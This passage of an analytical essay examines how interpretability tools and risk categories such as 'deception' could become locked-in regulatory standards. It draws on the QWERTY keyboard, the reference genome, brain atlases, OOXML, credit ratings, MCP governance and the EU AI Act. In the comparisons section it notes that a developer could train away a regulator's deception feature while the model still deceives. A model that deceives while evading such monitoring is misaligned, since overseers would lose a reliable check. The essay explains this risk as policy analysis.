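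A regulator that bans one of the options has an even stronger effect. Rysman studies a market in which competition between two standards can delay adoption of either, and finds that a planner can end the delay by eliminating one, because consumers then adopt the other immediately. This works whichever standard the planner eliminates, so quick adoption afterwards is not evidence that the planner chose correctly.

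Existing users are harder to move than newcomers. Suppose each of them loses two points by switching, because they have to learn B and rewrite their code. The first of A's 100 users to switch would go from 10.95 points to 8, and about 30 would have to move before the next one gained by following. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call this reluctance "excess inertia" and trace it to the unequal burden on early movers, who must tolerate incompatibility while everyone else waits.

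They also describe the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which people rush to a new standard without considering the harm to those they leave behind. An auditor with five years of results based on SAE features might see the 2026 return to neurons as an example. The newer researchers may well be right about the units, but even so, the auditor is left with records that few colleagues can still interpret.

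### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous alleged case of lock-in to a bad standard is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to reduce jamming. The arms maker Remington bought the manufacturing rights in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and other typewriters soon avoided the jamming problem altogether. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

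David explains this by three features of typing after people learned to do it by touch:

- Typists' skills and machines had to match, so an office's choice of keyboard depended on which one typists knew.
- Each keyboard became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, because both trained typists and suitable machines were easier to find.
- Typists could not easily unlearn a layout.

Because of the last of these, manufacturers adapted their machines to suit the typists. Changing a machine's keyboard was cheap, while retraining typists was expensive.

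David cited wartime US Navy experiments with a rival layout, co-designed by August Dvorak, to show that the result was a mistake. According to the Navy, typists who switched to that layout recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, describes their search for a Navy report on the two keyboards. Several large libraries couldn't find it, and they got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute. A comparison group of 18 typists got extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

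The two groups' gains were not comparable because the report measured them differently. For the Dvorak typists, it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests, instead of using only the first, cut the QWERTY typists' measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

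By contrast, in a 1950s test for the US General Services Administration, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. After that they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY. The groups were small, but studies of hand and finger movements also found differences of only a few per cent between the layouts.

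Suppose retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster. Someone who types for four hours a day would save about 11 minutes a day, and would need roughly two years of work to recover the 100 hours. Most people could reasonably decide not to bother. Reason points out that retraining is almost the only obstacle to changing the keyboard layout on a computer, and few users have changed it.

Liebowitz and Margolis therefore have the stronger argument about the keyboard. QWERTY is weak evidence that markets get stuck with much worse standards. But David's explanation of why the industry settled on a single layout doesn't depend on the Navy study, and it would work just as well if all the layouts were equally good.

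### Harmless, regrettable and remediable lock-in

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates three claims that people often treat as one when they say that history has locked in a standard. Dictionaries could be examples of all three.

- Harmless: the standard depends on history, but no alternative was better. This would be true of the two colour dictionaries in the first section, which describe the same activations equally well.
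- Regrettable: the standard was a sensible choice given what people knew, and later turned out to be worse than an alternative. If neurons prove to be better units, a 2024 rule based on SAE features would belong here.
- Remediable: people know, or could have known, of a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed all the costs of adopting it, and they still don't adopt it.

Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as a market failure only if it can be remedied, and they think such cases are rare because someone can usually profit by fixing them. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 points from technology A and 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice for everyone if more than 30 people adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that adopters who knew this and expected a large market would choose B. If only one person knew, that person could buy the rights to B, pay early adopters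 to use it, and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with 100 adopters, the owner of A could afford up to 1,450 points in such payments and the owner of B up to 2,090, so B should win the bidding.

The dictionary example partly supports them. If A's 100 users stay where they are, the first newcomer needs a payment of 1 point to choose B, the next needs 0.95, and the twenty-first needs nothing. The total is 10.5 points, far less than the 404 points that 101 people would gain, at 4 points each, if everyone used B. But if A already had 300 users, the same calculation gives a total of about 1,216 points, more than a hundred times as much.

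A rival dictionary also needs someone willing to subsidize its adoption. A company that gives its dictionary away has no later sales from which to recover the money, so it has less reason to pay than the owner of a patented product would. A public agency or charitable funder could pay instead, as could a lab that wanted its own vocabulary to become standard, whether or not it was the best. The leader can also use subsidies to defend its position, since Farrell and Saloner find that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently.

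David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objects that this definition makes remediable lock-in almost impossible to find. If leaving a bad standard were worth more than the full cost of leaving, rational people would already have left. The definition also ignores the loss to a society that spends heavily on escaping a bad standard, an expense it might have avoided by choosing more carefully at the start. David uses "lock-in" to mean only that a system has settled into a state, good or bad, that it won't leave without an outside shock.

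His advice to governments is more cautious than his critics feared. He wants officials to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers would, and to fund better information before anyone makes a commitment that is hard to reverse, rather than pick winners. He accepts that waiting has drawbacks. For dictionaries, this would mean funding comparisons between rival tools while A has 100 users, because changing course would be much harder at 300.

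### What converters can do

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four ways to make products work together. Users can converge through separate choices, a standards body can negotiate an agreement, everyone can follow a leader, or people can use converters or several systems at once. Only the last option doesn't require everyone to adopt the same standard.

In the dictionary example, suppose a converter lets users of B keep a share $q$ of the benefit of A's network, at a cost of $k$ to each user. B is then worth

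$$10 + 0.05 \times 100 \times q - k = 10 + 5q - k$$

and beats A's 11 points whenever $5q - k$ is more than 1. If the converter is free, it only has to preserve a little over a fifth of the benefit. A fairly poor converter can therefore break the lock-in, provided its errors don't fall on the results that matter most.

That condition is easy to meet for hook points, because a converter between two sets of names is little more than a lookup table. It is much harder to meet for dictionaries. Jiralerspong and Bricken's translations between Llama and Qwen, for example, worked for flattery but not for Qwen's Communist Party feature. A converter that translated flattery well but political censorship badly might preserve most of the average benefit and still mislead an auditor.

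Sometimes a report alone isn't enough to convert its risk categories to another scheme. Suppose an auditor flags 12 of 1,000 transcripts for "deception", but a regulator's scheme separates lying from concealment. The total doesn't show how many of the 12 belong in each category, so someone has to go back to the transcripts, which the developer may no longer have or may refuse to share.

Auditors can avoid some of these problems by running two dictionaries on the same model and reporting both sets of results. This takes more work, but it shows where the dictionaries disagree, which a converter would tend to hide. Converters can even strengthen a standard's position. If a regulator accepts new tools only when their results are translated into A's vocabulary, A remains the reference, and any finding that has no term in that vocabulary is lost.

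Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while smaller firms tend to favour it. Farrell and Klemperer describe competition between incompatible networks as unstable at first and then likely to tip to a monopoly, after which new firms struggle to enter. They think firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favour public policies that encourage compatibility.

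Interpretability suppliers have mostly been more open than this theory predicts. Outside developers extended Anthropic's circuit-tracer to other companies' models, and Neuronpedia hosts tools from several rivals. But most of them don't sell their dictionaries, and none yet has a regulator's endorsement to protect. They could become less open if being the official standard became valuable.

### Does interpretability fit the theory?

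David's first two conditions for lock-in are easy to find. An auditor's code, thresholds and experience all have to match the dictionary, and each becomes more useful as more people share it. His third condition, that investments are hard to reverse, is more doubtful.

The main reason for doubt is that developers keep replacing their models. A dictionary fits one place in one model, so a new model with different weights needs a new dictionary, and its users can reconsider their supplier. Suppose a share $s$ of A's network benefit carries over to the new model. The next version of A is worth $6 + 5s$ and the next version of B is worth 10, so A keeps its lead only if $s$ is more than 0.8. If auditors can reuse their code and training but have to learn a million new features, $s$ could easily be below 0.8.

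This reset is weaker than it looks. A base model's dictionary often works on the chat model built from it, and neurons keep their positions during fine-tuning. Researchers also replace their test models much more slowly than companies replace their products. Gerasimov and colleagues were still using GPT-2 in 2026, seven years after its release. And if everyone expects A's supplier to lead again on the next model, they may all follow it even if the old dictionary no longer works, by Katz and Shapiro's argument about expectations.

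The field's recent history is also evidence against strong lock-in to particular units. Researchers went back to neurons or took up NLAs and the J-lens even though Neuronpedia's tens of millions of features were a very large installed base. Many researchers kept looking units up in the same place as the units changed, so a catalogue or a file format may be a more likely source of lock-in than any one dictionary.

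AI agents should make switching easier still. They can rewrite an auditor's code for a new library, and Tigges and colleagues used them to write descriptions of neurons. In David's terms, many of the "typists" in interpretability may soon be programs that switch tools when someone changes their instructions. Agents could also reinforce a popular tool's lead, because coding models learn from public code, where that tool appears more often than its rivals. Auditors may then stay with it simply because they never see an alternative.

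Past audits are a harder problem for agents. To compare this year's model with one from 2026 in a new vocabulary, somebody has to run the new tool on the 2026 model. If that model is closed, outsiders never had its weights, and its developer may have stopped running it. Switching vocabularies would then break the record of comparable audits. This part of the network benefit survives the release of a new model and grows with every audit in the old vocabulary.

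### Where lock-in is most plausible

The four layers of a standard differ in how much carries over to the next model and how easily people can convert it:

| Layer | What carries over to a new model | Ease of conversion | Risk of harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Hook-point names and file formats | Usually easy | Low |
| Units | The training recipe, but usually not the dictionary | Hard | Low to moderate |
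| Names | The vocabulary and the labelling procedure | Easy to attempt, hard to check | Moderate |
| Risk categories | Almost everything | Often impossible without the old transcripts | Highest |

These ratings are judgements, because no one has measured switching costs in interpretability. Agreement on access may well last a long time, since Neuronpedia's hook-point names already cover several generations of models. This lock-in would be mostly harmless, because one clear set of names is about as good as another. It would do damage if the standard list left out a place in newer models where something important happened.

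Units are hard to convert, but researchers have to choose them again as new models and methods appear. The risk that one lab's ontology becomes the standard would be greater if researchers described every new model by mapping its features to those of one well-studied reference model. They would then keep using that model's dictionary after they had stopped using the model.

Feature labels can outlast the features they describe. *SAEExplainer* and *SAEVerbalizer* were both trained on Neuronpedia's labels, so they can apply an old way of describing features to dictionaries created after those labels were written.

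Risk categories are the most likely to lock in because they don't depend on any particular model or tool. A regulator can ask about "deception" in every model for decades, and each year's figures make the definition harder to change. People can replace the underlying dictionary without renaming the category, which makes it easier to adopt better tools. But a change in the reported rate of deception could then come from the new dictionary rather than the new model, unless auditors run both dictionaries on the same model for at least one round.

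## What happened when other fields adopted one party's reference?

Other fields have often adopted a reference from one person or company, usually because it was available early or already popular. Experts tended to notice its flaws long before most users stopped relying on it. By then, people had built records, software or laws on it, and these were harder to change than the reference itself.

### The human reference genome

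A laboratory looking for the cause of a genetic disease reads the patient's DNA in short fragments, matches each fragment to its place in a reference genome, and lists the differences. The Human Genome Project, an international effort, produced a draft of the reference in 2001 and an official version in 2003. Laboratories worldwide now use a version from 2013, GRCh38. According to *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* (Folland, Monahan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 people contributed to GRCh38, but about 70% of the sequence comes from one of them.

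A shared reference was useful because researchers could describe any variant by its position on the same map, and public databases could then count how many people had it. One of these databases, gnomAD, now covers 807,162 people. A variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare disease, so doctors use these counts to rule out harmless variants.

But the method only finds differences from the reference, and the reference can itself contain an unusual variant. *Evaluation of Liftover Tools* gives the example of factor V Leiden, an uncommon variant that raises the risk of blood clots. GRCh37, the version from 2009, contains this variant, so software that lists only differences would report nothing at that position for a patient with two copies of it. Similarly, if auditors described each new AI model by how it differs from a reference model, they would miss any flaw that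 both models share.

Missing sequence causes another kind of error. *A draft human pangenome reference* (2023) reports that 6.7% of GRCh38's main sequence was either unknown or simulated by computer. Researchers can study only what the reference covers, which the paper compares to searching under a streetlamp. *Re-Analysis on GRCh38 with the MANE Select Transcript* describes a case in which laboratories had missed disease-causing variants because GRCh37 lacked part of the relevant gene. Converting the old results to GRCh38 positions could not have helped, because those results did not include the variants. Finding them required matching the original fragments to GRCh38.

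In 2022, researchers completed the first gap-free human genome, but it was still a single genome. In 2023, the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium released the first draft of a broader replacement, a pangenome built from the genomes of 47 people. A pangenome stores many genomes as a network that branches wherever people's DNA differs. The draft added 119 million DNA letters to GRCh38, the existing reference genome, according to *Beyond the Human Genome Project*.

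*HPRC2* (Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) describes the second release, which became available in May 2025 and uses DNA from 230 people. The consortium chose most of the new participants with an algorithm that favoured people whose DNA added common variants not yet covered. The share of common small variants missing from the pangenome, measured against a US health study of about 440,000 people, fell from 8.1% to 0.6%. When the researchers included rarer variants, with frequencies as low as 0.1%, 17% were still missing.

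Laboratories have been much slower to change than the reference. Many still use GRCh37, which was released 17 years ago. gnomAD took six years to move to GRCh38 because moving such a database means reprocessing a huge number of genomes. Many standard tools still don't support the gap-free genome. The benefits of switching are also uncertain. Folland and colleagues describe a pangenome study of 287 patients that produced only one new diagnosis, so a laboratory with a limited budget may have good reason to wait.

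In a compromise that Folland and colleagues call surjection, a laboratory matches a patient's DNA to the pangenome, then translates the matches into positions on the old reference so that existing tools can use them. This is more accurate than using the old reference alone, but it lets everyone keep reporting results in the old coordinates.

### The Talairach brain atlas

Brains differ in size and shape, so researchers who scan them need a way to compare where activity occurs in different people. In 1988, Talairach and Tournoux published an atlas that gave each location three coordinates. They based it on the postmortem brain of one 60-year-old woman and labelled sections from only one hemisphere.

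The atlas also labeled Brodmann areas, regions that anatomists distinguish by how their cells are arranged. Its authors had not examined the cells, and *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem* reports that they chose the labels by comparing the brain with Brodmann's drawings by eye and drew no precise boundaries. The atlas still became the de facto standard of early brain imaging because it gave researchers a common set of coordinates. Others later turned it into an online tool, the Talairach Daemon, which supplied these rough labels automatically.

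Talairach and Tournoux themselves warned about the main problem. Their foreword, quoted in *Whole Brain Magnetic Resonance Image Atlases*, describes the method as precise "only for the brain under consideration". According to the same review, many users of the atlas and its derivatives probably don't know this.

A few years later, in the early 1990s, the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) made a better reference by averaging scans of 305 people. The group was still unrepresentative. It had 239 men and 66 women, all right-handed, with an average age of about 23, according to the MRC CBU Imaging Wiki's *MniTalairach* page. The researchers had also aligned the scans to landmarks from the Talairach atlas, so the new reference kept an approximate version of the old coordinates.

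Some users then went back to a single brain. SPM96, a widely used analysis program, came with one person's brain as its template. The MRC CBU Imaging Wiki's *Templates* page reproduces help text in which the program's developers later wrote that MNI had supplied the data but never recommended it as a standard. In 1998, MNI scanned one man 27 times to make an unusually sharp image for a different purpose. G-Node's *Colin 27 Average Brain, Stereotaxic Registration Model* explains that researchers adopted it as a template anyway because the detail was attractive. An average of many brains is blurry, so the single brain looked better on screen even though it was less representative. Auditors could be drawn to a dictionary from one model in the same way if its labels are crisp.

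Old results remained usable because researchers could convert them fairly well. Lancaster, Tordesillas-Gutiérrez and colleagues compared Talairach coordinates with those from a later MNI template in *Bias between MNI and talairach coordinates analyzed using the ICBM-152 brain template*. Brains fitted to the MNI template came out larger, tilted further nose-down and slightly lower. A simple formula can correct differences of this kind:

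$$p' = A\,p + t$$

Here $p$ lists the three coordinates in one system and $p'$ lists them in the other. The matrix $A$ rotates and resizes the brain, and $t$ shifts it. In 2021, *An ALE meta-analytical review of the neural correlates* used a converter to combine old Talairach results with newer ones and analysed 295 locations from studies of 535 people.

Researchers can convert coordinates correctly only if they know which system a study used. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (2008) calls the term "Talairach space" a "potent source of confusion" because authors used it for several different templates. In 2024, 36 years after the Talairach atlas was published, *How accurate are coordinate systems being used for transcranial magnetic stimulation?* listed it among the most widely used systems. Some researchers use it to aim magnetic pulses at the brain, although an earlier comparison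 had found smaller effects when pulses were aimed with Talairach coordinates than with scans of the individual patient.

### Microsoft's document format

Office Open XML is a file format for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Microsoft developed it for its Office programs and passed it to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard. In December 2006, Ecma submitted it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) under a "fast track" procedure for standards that industry has already developed. ISO (2008) reported that one aim of the format was to preserve documents from the previous two decades that newer software might no longer open.

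ISO already had a standard for the same purpose, OpenDocument, which did not come from Microsoft. The new specification was also about 6,000 pages long. According to ISO's internal account, published by Groklaw (2008), voting began in April 2007 after a one-month review. Reading the whole text in that month would have required about 200 pages a day, though national standards bodies could keep studying it during the vote.

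ISO's national members at first rejected Microsoft's OOXML format, then approved a revised version in April 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Mackie (2008) reports in *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals* that one complaint was that members might not have had time to see the final revisions before voting. The appeals failed because they didn't get the required support from two thirds of the members of two management boards. Internet News' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008) reports that six national members then questioned ISO's relevance.

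ISO never reversed the decision, and both formats are still international standards. The approval had some benefits, since a published specification helps other companies write programs that open Microsoft's files. But it also meant that governments that wanted an international standard no longer had to leave Microsoft to get one. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because Microsoft Office was already dominant and its format would probably have remained common without ISO's approval.

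### Credit ratings in US financial rules

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Private companies had sold these opinions to investors for decades before US regulators began to rely on them. In 1975, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. The SEC had to specify whose ratings counted, so it introduced the term "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (SEC, 2014).

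Other rules also came to rely on ratings. Money market funds, which many savers use like bank accounts, generally had to hold investments rated in one of the top two short-term grades. Orrick's *Section 939A* describes references to ratings in the tax code and, above all, in the Federal Reserve's capital requirements for banks. The opinions of private rating agencies now determined what many institutions could buy and how much capital they needed.

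In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many mortgage securities with the highest credit ratings turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered every federal agency to replace the references to credit ratings in its rules with another standard of creditworthiness.

Regulators had difficulty replacing credit ratings. Luis Aguilar, an SEC commissioner, said he was troubled by the plan to change the 1975 rule because the SEC had apparently not found an appropriate replacement, A-Team Insight reported. The Federal Reserve expected to remove its references to ratings only when it adopted new international rules on bank capital. In December 2013, more than three years after Congress gave the order, the SEC announced that it was removing ratings from several rules, including the one from 1975. Brokers can now use their own written procedures to judge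 whether a bond carries minimal risk, which reduces the official role of the rating agencies but makes brokers' judgements harder to compare.

The Act removed the legal reason to use ratings, but investors continued to use them and the agencies remained in business. This was a more limited correction than replacing a bad reference with a good one.

### The Model Context Protocol

An AI model is more useful if it can search a company's files or book a meeting. Without a common standard, developers need a separate connection between each AI application and each service. With 10 applications and 100 services, that could mean 1,000 connections. If everyone uses the same protocol, each application and service needs to implement it only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

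Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024 and let anyone use it. Microsoft added support to one of its products in March 2025. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, followed on 26 March, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "people love MCP". Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* reports that Google announced its support soon afterwards. TechRepublic noted at the time that the protocol becomes more valuable as more companies adopt it, which is the network effect described in the previous section.

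By December 2025, the protocol's software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month, and there were about 10,000 active servers, the programs that connect a service to AI applications. By July 2026, monthly downloads were close to half a billion, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a better sign of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August as in January.

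MCP's original design suited Anthropic's own product better than it suited later uses. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the designers had in mind a single application, such as Claude's desktop program, talking to a server on the same computer. The server stored information about the application until their session ended. This caused trouble for companies that ran many copies of a server, because either each request had to go back to the copy that held its session, or all the copies had to share their stored sessions.

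The version released on 28 July 2026 removed these sessions. Every request now contains the information needed to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond. The change broke compatibility with some existing software, but it came only 20 months after the protocol's release. The maintainers also promised to keep features working for at least 12 months after marking them for removal. Jaiswal points out that they had no formal policy before then, and breaking changes could come without warning.

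#### Who controls it?

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, and OpenAI and Block each contributed a project of their own.

Companies pay for a place in the foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation lists these prices for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

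| Membership | Price | Influence over the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate someone for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | Can nominate committee representatives and take part in working groups |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profits, universities and governments | No vote and no board seat |

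All eight platinum places are taken. At launch, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI held them. At $350,000 each, their fees come to $2.8 million. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, had just joined as a non-voting associate.

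One developer on a web standards mailing list called this a "pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied that other standards bodies also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. The fees don't directly buy control of the protocol, because each project makes its own technical decisions. The board decides on the foundation's budget, members and new projects.

For the Model Context Protocol (MCP), those decisions ultimately rest with two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who both work at Anthropic. Under the protocol's governance rules, they can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the six other core maintainers, who include employees of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Maintainers hold their roles as individuals, so they keep them if they change jobs.

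Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules. The six other core maintainers therefore couldn't remove the veto even if they all agreed. When Anthropic donated the protocol, the announcement on the Model Context Protocol blog acknowledged that "for MCP little changes". The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member can steer the foundation's work alone, and that it holds the trademarks itself. This is true of members as companies, but two employees of one member still have the final say over the protocol. (Whether a neutral home is enough to keep a standard open is a question for a later section.)

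Competitors have some protection because the licence lets them copy the specification and develop their own version. Anthropic would risk losing them if its employees used the veto to favour Claude. This protection weakens as more services depend on the official version.

### Why were some references corrected sooner?

| Reference | Came from | Could users see the errors? | Could they convert old work? | Did law require it? | Correction |
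|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | More than 20 people, with about 70% from one | Often not | Partly | No | First pangenome 22 years after the draft; many laboratories still use the 2009 version |
| Talairach atlas | One woman's brain | Experts could | Mostly | No | Averaged template within a few years; old atlas still in use in 2024 |
| Office Open XML | Microsoft | Critics objected before approval | Mostly | No, but it was an official standard | ISO kept it beside OpenDocument |
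| Credit ratings | Private rating agencies | Not clearly until the crisis | Not the main obstacle | Yes, from 1975 | Congress acted after 35 years and the SEC finished removing them from the 1975 rule after 38 |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | Yes | Yes, by rewriting software | No | Major redesign after 20 months |

These well-known cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often a reference from one source causes trouble, but they do suggest why the delays were so different.

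MCP's flaw was expensive for the companies that ran large servers, and they knew the cause. A laboratory that misses a variant because the reference lacks part of a gene may never find out. Interpretability is more like the laboratory's case. If a dictionary has no feature for a certain kind of deception, the auditor gets a clean report and no error message.

Recognizing a reference's problems isn't enough to keep it from becoming the standard, though. Talairach and Tournoux described their atlas's problems in its foreword, but researchers kept using the atlas because their colleagues' results were in its coordinates. Critics of Office Open XML objected before the final decision but lost the vote.

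Converting coordinates between templates kept decades of brain-imaging results usable, which made it easier to adopt a new template. But it also made it easier to stay with the old coordinates, as surjection does in genetics. Raw data was more useful than a converter in both the missing-gene case and gnomAD's move to GRCh38, because researchers could reanalyse the original DNA fragments. This is a reason for auditors to keep more than the list of features that fired, by storing activations or transcripts or keeping access to old models.

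MCP also had the advantage that hardly anyone needs to compare this year's tool calls with those from 2024, so developers can forget the old version once they have updated their software. Auditors who want to know whether models are becoming more deceptive over time can't forget the old reference, because they have to compare results across years.

Law is the clearest obstacle to change in the five cases, but it also ended the reliance on ratings. Congress could order all the agencies to start replacing them, although it took years for each agency to revise its own rules and find a substitute. Nobody can give such an order to the world's genetics laboratories, which may be one reason so many still use a reference from 2009.

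### Where the comparisons fail

A patient's genes and the shape of a brain stay the same whichever reference a laboratory uses, so better measurements can reveal an old reference's mistakes. AI developers, however, can change the model being measured. If regulators judged models by one dictionary's "deception" feature, a developer could penalise that feature in training, as the Qwen team did with a Chinese-language feature. The feature could then stop firing even if the model still deceived people. Developers could also make the standard more accurate by training models whose units matched its definitions. A regulator would need other evidence to tell which had happened.

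People also have far more in common than AI models do. Nearly every stretch of one person's DNA has a counterpart in another's, and all healthy brains have the same major parts, so researchers can add more people to a pangenome or average their brain scans. Llama and Qwen have no shared positions to line up in this way. Adding a model to a jointly trained dictionary can also change the features it finds for all the models, whereas adding a person to a pangenome leaves everyone else's DNA unchanged.

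Credit ratings are a closer match on this point, because banks could design mortgage securities to earn a top rating. But ratings predict repayment, so defaults eventually expose the bad ones. Successful deception may leave no such record, so a regulator might take much longer to discover that a deception measure had failed, or never discover it.

The document format and MCP also differ from feature labels because they are agreements about how to store or send information. Such agreements can be clumsy or unfair, but a feature label is a claim about what is happening inside a model, so it can be false even if every company accepts it.

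AI companies adopted MCP, a rival's standard, within months, but it is a weaker precedent than it seems. It belongs to the access layer of the four described earlier, along with hook-point names and file formats. OpenAI gained thousands of ready-made connections by adopting MCP, and it could test whether they worked. It would gain much less from adopting Anthropic's definition of deception, which might make OpenAI's models look worse and would be far harder to test.

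## How does a developer's tool become a regulator's tool?

Officials can adopt a developer's tool even if no rule names it. Laws often describe the result officials want and leave the method open, so evaluators choose from the available tools, many of which come from AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already uses Petri, an Anthropic program for testing how models behave, though AISI is a government research body and can't impose rules on companies. Official use of feature dictionaries is still hypothetical in the EU, where the legal article on evaluating advanced models doesn't name them or any other interpretability tool.

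### What EU law asks for

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the legal category that covers large language models such as Claude and GPT. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. Article 93 then lets it ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

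The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation (RGPD, *Article 92*). The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (Blue Note Logic, *Article 92*). A normal API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model) returns only text, not the activations that a dictionary needs. "Technical means and tools" may be broad enough to include activations, but the article doesn't mention them, so a developer could object.

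If the developer agrees, the experts will need a feature dictionary for that model. If the model is closed, the developer probably has the only one. Training another would require activations from billions of tokens, most likely collected on the developer's machines. Experts with limited time might well accept the existing dictionary. The developer's units and labels would then shape an official evaluation, even though no official had chosen them.

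Harmonised standards are a slower and more formal route. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their committee negotiates the text, and the Commission checks it before citing it in the Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply.

A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough, and most would rather follow the standard. If the committee named one dictionary, even as an example, companies with no other reason to prefer it would start using it.

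Under Article 41, the Commission can issue its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A company that departs from these has to justify its alternative as at least equivalent. This takes the decision away from the committee, but the officials who write the specifications would still need a technical starting point, and they might find it in developers' published methods.

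Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* reports that the standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline, and that the Commission responded by proposing to postpone parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028. The late standards cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or people at a border. General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act, and until they have a harmonised standard, developers can use the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A committee that later writes the standard will probably start from the Code, which makes the Code's terms more likely to end up in the standard.

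### Companies fill in the details when standards are late

Just Security argues that companies are already setting standards by default. A company that has to certify its system without a published specification must decide for itself what the requirement means. When something goes wrong, the company's written record of that decision may be the only detailed account available to a court or regulator.

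If a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud and no standard specifies an acceptable rate of false accusations, the agency or its supplier picks one. Something like this happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority's risk-scoring algorithm led to false accusations against about 26,000 families. According to Just Security, no outside benchmark existed that could have forced an earlier correction.

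The first half of this argument is well supported, since the European standards are late and companies are writing their own definitions. The second half is a prediction. Courts could reject a company's definition as self-serving, and Just Security acknowledges that companies take this risk. But a court that rejects a definition needs a replacement, and it would have few alternatives for describing the inside of a language model.

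US employment law shows how long a measurement can last once officials adopt it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but it doesn't specify how to measure a disparity. Federal guidelines did that in 1978. They compare the rates at which an employer selects people from each group, and they generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of a problem. If an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is

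$$\frac{42/100}{60/100} = 0.70$$

which is below 0.80. Officials wrote these guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests. Employers who use AI to choose staff still work under them, Just Security reports, because neither Congress nor the responsible agency has written a version for machine learning.

A regulator that wanted to use a "deception" feature would also need a threshold. An official with no better number might adopt the 99th percentile, which Anthropic has already published as its threshold for flagging transcripts. Anthropic chose it to select transcripts for closer study, not to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell.

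The same thing can happen to words. The 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. In the framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means in context. Researchers who study activations call their work interpretability, but most of it is what NIST calls explainability. A company could therefore promise "interpretability" in NIST's sense without examining a model's internals.

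Just Security traces this sort of confusion to a gap between engineers, who think about how systems fail and how to test them, and lawyers, who think about who is responsible and what people can challenge. The most detailed parts of the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, covered tests for dangerous capabilities, but they didn't specify how the results should affect liability. A "deception" score would raise the same difficulty, because an engineer might treat it as a reason to run more tests and a lawyer might treat it as evidence of fault.

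### Banks already have to explain their models

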